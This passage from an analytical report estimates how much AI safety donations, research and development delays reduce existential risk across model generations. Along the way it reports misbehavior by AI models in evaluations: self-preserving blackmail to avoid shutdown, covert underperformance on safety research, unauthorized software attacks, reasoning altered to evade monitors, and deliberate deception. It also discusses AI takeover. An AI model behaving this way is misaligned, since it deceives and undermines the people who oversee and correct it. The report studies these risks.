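Such practice is useful only if weak and strong models share their flaws. A shared cause makes it easier to find the problem early, even though it makes small uniform cuts in risk less valuable. The worrying case is a flaw that all powerful models share but no weak model shows. Dung and Mai's list includes this possibility, since a technique may work only up to some level of capability.

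The table compares the effects of different kinds of dependence. The total risk without the contribution is 33% in every row except those with a 30% hazard, where it is 35%.

| Kind of dependence | Gain in final survival |
|---|---|
| None, with twenty hazards of 2% | 0.27δ |
| Shared hazard of 5% or 0.1% | 0.20δ |
| Shared hazard of 30% or 0.1% | 0.015δ |
| Each prevented catastrophe doubles the later hazards | 0.23δ |
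| Each prevented catastrophe halves the later hazards | 0.30δ |
| Prevented catastrophe leads to a permanent end of the danger | 0.33δ |
| Solution that works for all generations, hazards of 2% | 0.33δ |
| Solution that works for all generations, shared hazard of 30% or 0.1% | 0.35δ |

(Own calculation.)

A shared cause can greatly reduce a donor's chance of changing the outcome even when the total risk is low. Kosonen's donor faces a total risk of 0.1%, and if the events are independent, spreading that risk over twenty generations barely changes her chance of making a difference. But suppose the 0.1% is the chance that we live in a world with a 30% hazard at every generation, and that there is otherwise no risk. If her $10,000 reduces each hazard by 1 ten-millionth of its size, her chance of changing the final outcome falls from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 1.5 trillion. If the gift instead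 has a 1 in 10 million chance of solving the problem for every generation, her chance returns to 1 in 10 billion (own calculation).

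## Checking whether the contribution lasts across model generations

A single contribution can lower the hazard at twenty generations only if it keeps working on models that nobody has designed yet. The calculations so far mostly assume that it does. Work that helps at only one generation gives a twentieth of the gain, and most safety research probably falls between these two cases.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

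In Gan's model, the stock of safety knowledge, K, multiplies every later hazard by e^(−K). (Gan calls the stock S, but this report uses S for survival.) At the usual level of effort, K grows by 0.086 a month, which gives the 8.3% monthly cut in later hazards. A year of research multiplies later hazards by about 0.36, and Gan uses the same figure in papers on racing companies and international agreements.

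A donor who adds a tiny amount δ to the stock multiplies every later hazard by e^(−δ), or about 1 − δ. This is the uniform proportional cut used in the earlier formulas, so we can't use the basic version of the model to check whether such a cut is realistic.

The estimate that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard assumes that the AI Futures Project's regulation, under which the risk is 40%, works like a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research. Gan says that nobody has measured the effect. If such a pause reduced the risk only to 60%, a month of research would remove about 3.6% of later hazard (own calculation).

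Even if 8.3% is right on average, extra effort has a smaller effect. Half of the learning in Gan's scenario needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn something by studying the models they have deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power used for safety. Doubling that computing power speeds up learning by only 21%, and increasing it twentyfold makes learning 2.7 times as fast. A 1% increase speeds up learning by 0.25%, so a donor who assumes her money does as much as the average dollar would overstate her effect fourfold (own calculation).

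The model's most striking result comes from a policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay. A company first puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year. It then follows its original full-speed development schedule, a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can spend the rest on safety.

With a full year of learning and all spare computing power devoted to safety, the risk of catastrophe falls to 2% if safety research is as productive as assumed, compared with 75% at full speed. The risk is 8% if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, which is the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps monthly risk under the regulator's cap. But customers get nothing for the first 30 months.

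The policy works because what researchers learn from the first, fairly safe models keeps protecting people from the last and most dangerous ones.

### When knowledge fades

Gan also tries a version in which knowledge loses value as models become more capable, so that half of what researchers know at the start of the takeoff no longer helps by the end. Without this loss, a 12-month pause for safety research at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 15%, but with it, the pause leaves a risk of about 31%. Learn-then-replay would then stay under the cap only if safety research were more productive than the scenario assumes.

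Fading can also change when research is most useful. If knowledge fades and safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to start the pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk by a further 3 percentage points. Without fading, the same rise in productivity is not enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Losing half of the knowledge over a takeoff of ten model generations is fairly slow decay, since about 93% would survive each generation (own calculation). A technique that relies on the details of one model could become useless much sooner.

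Suppose that a contribution cuts the hazard by a fraction δ at the first generation, and that the cut fades by half each generation. The cuts add up to

δ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) ≈ 2δ,

so the total effect is about two generations' worth, however long the series is. In the illustrative series of twenty generations at 2%, a contribution that starts with a cut of one in a million raises final survival by 2.7 in 100 million. A lasting cut would raise it by ten times as much.

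| Share of the cut that survives each new generation | Total effect, in generations' worth | Gain in final survival, per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 27 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 12 |
| 75% | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0% | 1 | 1.4 |

(Own calculation, for a first cut of one in a million.)

When hazards rise, the timing of a fading contribution matters too. If Gan's full-speed scenario is divided into ten generations with equal steps of capability, a lasting hazard cut of δ from the first generation on raises final survival by 0.35δ. A cut that starts at the same point but halves each generation raises it by only 0.03δ, because little of the cut remains when the hazard is highest. Starting the same fading cut at the ninth generation raises final survival by 0.10δ (own calculation).

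A donor who doesn't know how long her contribution will last should average the possible total effects, not the rates of fading. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of working for all twenty generations and a 90% chance of working for only one. Its expected effect is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 generations' worth, compared with about 2 for a method certain to lose half its effect each generation. The unlikely case in which the method lasts contributes 2 of the 2.9 (own calculation).

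### Evidence that safety work carries over

Safety training can carry over to situations not covered in training, and much of the published evidence is about this. For a hazard model, however, it matters more whether the method still works on later, more capable models.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios that tempt an AI to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

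Training the model on conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced misbehavior to about zero, even though these conversations looked very different from the test, where the AI itself has to act. This training needed only a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples that resembled the test. In related experiments, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

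Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less encouraging, and writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who also describe a narrow success. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training can carry over to new situations, but this depends on the training, and a model that does well on a test can still fail elsewhere.

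None of this shows that a method will still work several generations later. A new model doesn't automatically inherit the last one's good behavior, so developers have to apply their methods again. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, which is the most direct evidence here that the knowledge lasts. But the company changed other parts of its training over the same period, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to more capable models.

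They also describe a method that stopped being enough. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. That had worked for models used mainly for chat, but it left gaps once models began to use tools and act on their own. Part of the fix was easy. Adding tool descriptions to the same training exercises helped, even though the model never needed the tools, so the old work was still worth building on despite having lost some of its value.

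Reading a model's written reasoning may be losing value faster. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, an article in the Financial Express, reports how often successive OpenAI models altered their visible reasoning when told to. GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. A monitor that relies on this reasoning is less trustworthy if the model can control what it shows. Lindsey reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason the interpretability team is putting more effort into monitoring what happens inside models.

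New faults can also appear in later models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the main result, which is that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task looked like safety research, but about 16% when a matched task looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap.

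The Chinese news site IT之家 adds in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026) that the gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI could not determine the exact cause. OpenAI found no evidence of strategic sabotage and thinks the simplest explanation is excessive caution. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded every case where the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt.

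A year earlier, OpenAI had reported good progress against a related problem in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which describes training that taught o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate at which they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3. The tests were different and Astra may not have had the same training, so Astra's fault doesn't show that the effect of this training had worn off. But success with one generation didn't prevent a similar kind of fault from appearing in a later one.

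Astra's fault also matters because developers increasingly use AI to do safety research. If the fault slowed all such research by the same proportion as in the test, productivity would fall to 10/16, or about 0.63, of its former level. In Gan's scenario, that is below the 0.69 that learn-then-replay needs to stay under the cap (own calculation). This comparison is pessimistic, since people can notice the problem and use another model. One OpenAI researcher whose project had stalled for days switched models and quickly made progress.

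Different risks can also change in opposite directions between generations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Financial Express. But in simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorized attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gan's K lowers all hazards by the same proportion, which simplifies calculation but is hard to reconcile with such mixed results.

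Some researchers think developers can keep models safe as they advance. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that safeguards can improve incrementally along with the models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, points out that AI progress has been very smooth, which gives people many chances to learn from mistakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025), also of Anthropic, considers current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If Leike is right, old safety work may keep its value, but only because people keep updating it. A donor who pays for the original research can't then take all the credit for its effect ten generations later.

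### How other people respond

A contribution's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If another team would have found the same method three generations later, a gift that pays for it now buys only three generations of protection, even if the method works forever. In the series of twenty generations, that reduces the gain from 27 in 100 million to about 4 in 100 million. If the method's effect halves each generation, the other team's later discovery reduces the gain only slightly, because the method would only ever provide the equivalent of two generations of full protection, and 1.75 of that comes in the first three generations. Multiplying separate discounts for fading and for the later discovery would therefore count some of the loss twice (own calculation).

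Developers may also use added safety to go faster. Under a regulator's cap on monthly hazard, the company in Gan's model slows down just enough to stay at the limit. Extra safety knowledge lets it speed up until the hazard reaches the limit again. While the cap binds, a contribution doesn't lower the monthly hazard, but it can lower total risk by shortening the company's time at the limit.

The offset is smaller in Gan's model of three racing companies without a cap. Requiring each company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the total risk from 75% to 53.6%. If the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall to about 46%. They race faster because each month of delay removes less danger, which cancels about a fifth of the reduction in cumulative hazard they would get at the old speed (own calculation).

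A method has a larger effect when other companies copy it. If three companies each account for a third of the hazard, a method reduces the total three times as much when all of them use it as when only one does. Amodei says Anthropic aims for this kind of spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and they have a commercial reason to match good practices. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

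Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and he considers even the best current practices inadequate. The same concern applies when a donor funds any safety work that makes its developer more competitive, because any resulting acceleration counts against the benefit of the technique spreading.

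Some contributions make later safety research more productive. Model Spec Midtraining, a method from Anthropic, may be one. It teaches an AI the content of the document describing how it should behave, so that later alignment training generalizes better. Better tools like this would make K grow faster. In Gan's full-speed scenario, making safety research 1% more productive throughout the takeoff lowers the cumulative hazard by about 1.3%. Nearly five extra days of the whole industry's safety research before the takeoff would have the same effect (own calculation). An improvement that came late in the takeoff would lower the hazard by less, because the extra knowledge would have less time to build up.

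### Buying time

Slowing down AI development can also contribute to safety. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next major model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

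The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days in the Project's model, although the Project thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because research and development continue during a pretraining delay.

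Even a complete halt to capability research would lose some of its effect, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, a company that halts this research for the first six weeks of the takeoff, then returns to spending half of its computing power on it, reaches the end of the takeoff only about 15 days late. A 12-month halt delays the end by about five months (own calculation). Any safety knowledge gained during the halt remains.

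A shorter delay can have a larger effect if it applies to every new model. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects that if Anthropic did this throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

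In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are not longer because, during the wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

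One company's delay helps less if others carry on. In Gan's model of racing companies, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. Competitors that learn from the leader may also slow down involuntarily. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely, so a slowdown in the United States would probably slow China somewhat too.

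The value of a delay depends on the safety research done during it. At the start of the takeoff in Gan's scenario, a one-month delay with the usual safety effort reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as models become more dangerous, and from month 15.9 onward, waiting with the current model adds more risk than the research removes. If the company moves its capability research budget to safety during the delay, a one-month delay at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.255.

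If a 2.5-day delay at the start applied to the whole frontier, it would raise the chance of survival by about 0.24 percentage points with the usual safety effort, or 0.52 points if capability researchers' computing power went to safety. If the total risk were 5% instead of 75%, the 0.24-point gain would fall to about 0.03 points. If nobody learned anything useful in those 2.5 days, the delay would raise the risk very slightly (own calculation).

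These figures are for the whole delay, which no single person brings about. Someone who increased the probability of such a delay by 1 in 1,000 would raise the chance of survival by about 2.4 in a million in the 75% scenario, and by about 0.3 in a million if the total risk were 5% (own calculation).

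## Deciding when the danger ends

Safety research or a few days of delay may help humanity survive the next several generations of AI, but how much that helps in the long run depends on what comes afterward. Most of the calculations so far stop after twenty generations or at the end of an 18-month takeoff, and count humanity as safe if it survives that long. If the danger never ends, a contribution can delay the catastrophe but can't prevent it.

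### Why a low hazard is not enough

A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run. At 0.1% per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is about 1 in 22,000 (own calculation). Trammell and Aschenbrenner state more generally that humanity can survive indefinitely only if the cumulative hazard over the whole future is finite.

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard falls toward zero fast enough. Suppose it is 20% in the first century and 20%/n in the nth, so 10% in the second and 5% in the fourth. The chance of survival is about 5% after a million centuries and keeps shrinking toward zero. If the hazard is 20%/n² instead, humanity has a 70% chance of surviving forever (own calculation).

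Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave asteroids and other natural dangers out of their model, so "forever" is not literal. They cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. A risk that low would still allow a future of thousands of centuries.

The point at which the danger ends affects both the probability that a contribution gets humanity to safety and how much future there is to gain. Expected value multiplies the two, so it can hide which one has changed.

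### A simple model of a future without an end to the danger

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, develops a model by the philosopher Toby Ord and by Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

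Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

A higher risk gives the donor more chance to prevent a catastrophe, but it also shortens the future she would save. These two effects cancel, so halving the risk this century is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

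If she instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, her contribution is worth less when the background risk is high. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20%, but 0.5 centuries when it is 0.2% (own calculation).

A cut that lasts forever does more. Thorstad shows that lowering the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth v/r × f/(1 − f), which for a tiny cut δ is about δv/r. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Using that as the risk for every century gives these results:

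| Contribution | Chance of stopping a catastrophe | Centuries gained if it does | Expected gain in centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk this century | δ/6 | 6 | δ |
| Cuts the risk in every century | δ | 6 | 6δ |

(Own calculation.)

The lasting cut is six times as valuable because it is six times as likely to stop a catastrophe, and the stakes are the same for both cuts. Neither cut gives humanity any chance of surviving forever.

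Even large, permanent cuts in risk can have modest value in this model. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth just N centuries.

Even if the danger never ends, the $10,000 gift to AI safety can still save more lives on average than bednets. Suppose each century has ten billion people who live for 100 years. If the total risk is one in six per century, surviving this century is worth six centuries, or 60 billion lives. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving them amounts to six lives on average, compared with 2.5 for bednets. The gift saves more lives on average as long as the total risk is below 40% per century (own calculation). The danger does have to end to justify the enormous values that some philosophers assign to preventing extinction.

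Population may matter more here. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which low birth rates limit the total number of future people to 20 to 30 billion, even with no risk of extinction. That is close to the 25 billion at which Kosonen's two gifts do equal good.

### When future centuries are worth more

Future centuries could also be worth more than this one, for example because more people will live in them or lives will be better. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, or to the square or cube of that number.

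| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The figures are in units of this century's value. Growth makes preventing a catastrophe more valuable without changing the probability of preventing it. The increase is largest when risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive to the more valuable centuries.

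Cubic growth could come from settling space in every direction at a constant speed. Christian Tarsney compares spending $1 million on long-term survival with spending it on present-day health. In his model, humanity starts to expand in a thousand years at a tenth of the speed of light, and the long-term spending does more good if extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad changes the model so that settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145%. Thorstad acknowledges that digital minds might expand faster than humans, so the threshold depends on which of them settle space.

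### The time of perils

The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which would allow a long future despite the present danger. People often credit the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that some civilizations learn to control their dangerous technologies and others destroy themselves.

Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries and r′ per century after that. A cut of a fraction f in this century's risk is worth

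f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r′)/r′.

The first term is the value gained during the perilous period, which is at most f × v. In the second term, f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) is the probability that the contribution gets humanity through the whole period, and v(1 − r′)/r′ is the value of the safe future. The length of the perilous period therefore affects the probability of reaching safety, and the later risk affects the value of getting there.

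Thorstad concludes that the value can be astronomical only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. With a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period, a 10% cut this century has these values, in centuries:

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
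| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway and may do better to enjoy the time left.

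### Reasons to doubt a safe future

People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful, so Thorstad argues that their reasoning would naturally lead them to expect more danger later. He examines three reasons the risk might fall anyway.

The first reason to expect the danger to end is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united or more patient. Thorstad finds that this lacks detail. Many countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would make a government responsible for at most twenty times as many people. By his reasoning, this could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to that government. But cutting the risk from 20% per century to 0.1% requires a 200-fold reduction (own calculation). Political reforms can make governments more patient,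 but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

A second explanation is that settling other planets would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. This would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth. Settlements many light-years apart might be safer, but building them would take millennia.

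The third explanation is Aschenbrenner's argument, in an earlier paper, that richer societies would spend more on safety until existential risk fell toward zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. His main objections are that in the model the risk comes from consumption rather than technology, and that the model assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to leave the spending to others.

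Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism of the earlier one. In the newer model, technology can raise the hazard directly, which answers Thorstad's first objection. Its main results still assume the best possible policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite others who argue that real policy is far from that.

A safe future also depends on people who aren't born yet. Thorstad distinguishes *period risk*, such as the risk in one century, from *cumulative risk* over many. People today can influence the risk over the next few decades, but low cumulative risk over a million years requires thousands of generations to be careful. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, and the target is an average of one in a million per century, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to meet it.

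This objection is weaker if the danger lasts only a few years. The same people and companies could then influence the whole series, so a donor could reasonably try to reduce its total risk.

### Whether AI could end the danger

Thorstad doesn't try to answer the argument that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. He says the questions are too difficult for one paper. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* supports the argument by arguing that superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology.

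The argument works best if alignment has to be solved only once. If each generation of AI creates a new alignment problem, as Cappelen and colleagues expect over the long run, AI could remove the danger from engineered viruses and still be dangerous itself. A single entity powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe might also prevent people from changing how it governs them, and a permanent loss of human control is itself a terminal catastrophe.

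*High risk, low reward* treats the later risk as a known number, but a donor has to allow for several possible values. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a blog reply to Thorstad, argues that people should assign a substantial probability to advanced AI reducing extinction risk per century to about zero.

Even a modest probability has a large effect on expected value. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that the later risk will be 0.01% per century, and a 90% chance that it will be 10%. The expected length of the safe future is

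0.1 × 9,999 + 0.9 × 9 ≈ 1,008 centuries.

If the donor used the average risk of about 9% instead, she would expect the future to last only ten centuries (own calculation). She should average the lengths of the possible futures, not the risks. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a long future because it is unlikely. But it doesn't show that 10% is a reasonable probability, and nearly all of the expected value depends on that guess.

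### What the takeoff models leave out

Gan's takeoff models assume a very short time of perils, since they count no hazard after AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

A small cut δ raises the chance of getting through the takeoff by 0.35δ regardless of the later risk, but the later risk has a huge effect on what getting through is worth.

| Later risk per century | Expected centuries after the takeoff | Expected gain in centuries | Gain in the chance of surviving 100 centuries after the takeoff |
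|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 3,500δ | 0.34δ |
| 0.1% | 999 | 350δ | 0.31δ |
| 1% | 99 | 34δ | 0.13δ |
| 10% | 9 | 3δ | 0.000009δ |

(Own calculation, leaving out any value during the takeoff itself.)

Lowering the later risk from 0.1% to 0.01% makes the contribution ten times as valuable, but raises the chance that it secures another 100 centuries only from 0.31δ to 0.34δ. However low the later risk, this chance can't exceed 0.35δ. Lowering that risk therefore does little to reassure a donor who worries that her probability of making a difference is too small, unless the risk would otherwise be so high that surviving the takeoff would only delay the catastrophe.

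The result also depends on the total risk during the takeoff. If that risk were 5% instead of 75%, the cut would be worth about 49δ centuries at a later risk of 0.1% (own calculation).

Some of Gan's other results don't depend on the danger ending. In the model of racing companies, each company weighs the chance of surviving the takeoff against the rewards of arriving early. If a later danger reduced all of those rewards by the same fraction, every company's best speed would stay the same (own calculation), though humanity's chance of long-term survival would fall.

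### How long a cut has to last

If the danger ends soon, a contribution doesn't need to last long. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* measures risk by the year and compares risk reductions that last from one year to 2,000 years. It considers constant risk, a time of perils, two separate dangerous periods (which Muñoz Morán calls great filters), and a risk that decays toward a low level.

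| How long the cut lasts | Constant risk | Time of perils | Two great filters | Decaying risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1δ | 18δ | 15δ | 1.1δ |
| 5 years | 5δ | 89δ | 73δ | 5.2δ |
| 50 years | 47δ | 884δ | 725δ | 50δ |
| 500 years | 302δ | 2,070δ | 1,700δ | 319δ |
| 2,000 years | 443δ | 3,120δ | 3,820δ | 485δ |

(Own calculation from Muñoz Morán's results for a 0.01% cut. Each figure is in years of human life at today's level of value.)

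The constant-risk column follows a simple formula. If the risk is r per year and the cut lasts P years, its value is

δ × [1 − (1 − r)^P] / r.

The part in brackets is the total risk over the P years, and 1/r is the expected number of years gained if the contribution stops a catastrophe. An annual risk of 0.22%, or 20% per century, reproduces the figures in the table. A longer-lasting cut is more likely to stop a catastrophe, but each extra year adds less than the one before, because humanity may not survive to benefit from it.

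With a time of perils, a five-year cut is worth about 18 times as much as under constant risk, because the safe future is longer, but it is still worth less than a century per unit of δ. In Muñoz Morán's worked example of a time of perils, the later risk is 0.01% per year, or about 1% per century, so even the safe period isn't very safe by Thorstad's standard. Cubic growth would make the five-year cut about six million times as valuable (own calculation from the same results).

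A second filter lowers the value of a five-year cut in risk by only 18%, since humanity would probably survive that filter too. A cut that lasts 2,000 years is worth more with two filters than with one because it protects people during both.

Muñoz Morán doubts that many cuts in risk last beyond 50 years. Politics and technology can undo them, and someone else would probably have taken a similar step eventually. This limit is not a serious problem for a takeoff of 18 or even 30 months. One of Muñoz Morán's examples is a law restricting computing power for AI that the next government is expected to repeal after five years. Such a law could last through the whole takeoff, provided that it passed in time and did not just delay the takeoff until its repeal. But safety research can lose its effect within months if new models make it obsolete.

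### Reaching safety sooner

Nobody knows when the danger will end, and that uncertainty changes a donor's chance of making a difference. Suppose the hazard is h per generation and the danger ends with probability q per generation. Treating both as continuous rates, the chance that safety comes before catastrophe is

S = q / (q + h).

If each generation carries a 2% hazard and a 5% chance of reaching safety, the probability S of reaching safety before a catastrophe is 71%. Without a catastrophe, the danger would last 20 generations on average. Cutting the hazard by a small fraction δ raises S by δ × S × (1 − S), or about 0.20δ, compared with 0.27δ when the danger is certain to end after 20 generations (own calculation).

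Increasing the rate at which safety arrives by a small proportion is worth as much as lowering the hazard by the same proportion, because S depends only on the ratio of the two. This is the basic case for speeding up technology, but it fails if moving faster also raises the hazard.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the hazard depends only on the level of technology, faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. This lowers total risk if later technology is safe enough for long-term survival to be possible, and otherwise makes no difference. Stopping progress permanently would leave humanity facing a constant positive hazard, which would make an eventual catastrophe certain.

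They also give a reason to expect safety to improve. In their model, new technology raises the hazard unless society gives up some consumption to control it. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the best policy is to spend more on safety. Under that policy, the hazard first rises and then falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

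In their example, the hazard is now about 0.1% per year and starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers for clarity, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

The effect on step hazard is less certain. Good policy can make acceleration safer if one precaution covers several projects. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps protect against the risks of many biological experiments. Policy helps less if every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

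These results apply to technology as a whole, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that speeding up only the dangerous technology can increase the risk. In one of their examples, safety measures improve steadily with calendar time, however fast technology advances. Accelerating the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

AI development in Gan's scenario is closer to that example, because researchers need time to learn how to make models safe. If the racing companies all moved at the same speed, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 6%.

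*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also considers the dangers that AI might remove. Delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is comparatively low.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since existing people will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The argument does not consider humanity's long-term future. Bostrom also planned to analyze the timing that would minimize existential risk, but he leaves that for future work in the forum version of the paper.

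The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), divides development into two phases. For many of the settings tested in the paper, the best strategy is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

A pause can make sense even for people who are already alive. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so about 0.06% would die during a one-month delay in the arrival of superintelligence. At the start of Gan's takeoff, a one-month delay with the usual safety research raises the chance of survival from 25% to about 28%. For the people alive at the time, that gain far outweighs the deaths during the delay (own rough calculation).

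But in Gan's scenario, it is better to pause early, while Bostrom would usually wait until the AI is nearly ready. A late pause is dangerous there because of the models already in use. A developer might avoid some of that danger by keeping its newest system out of use during the pause, if it could keep the system contained.

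## Judging whether the probability is too small to count

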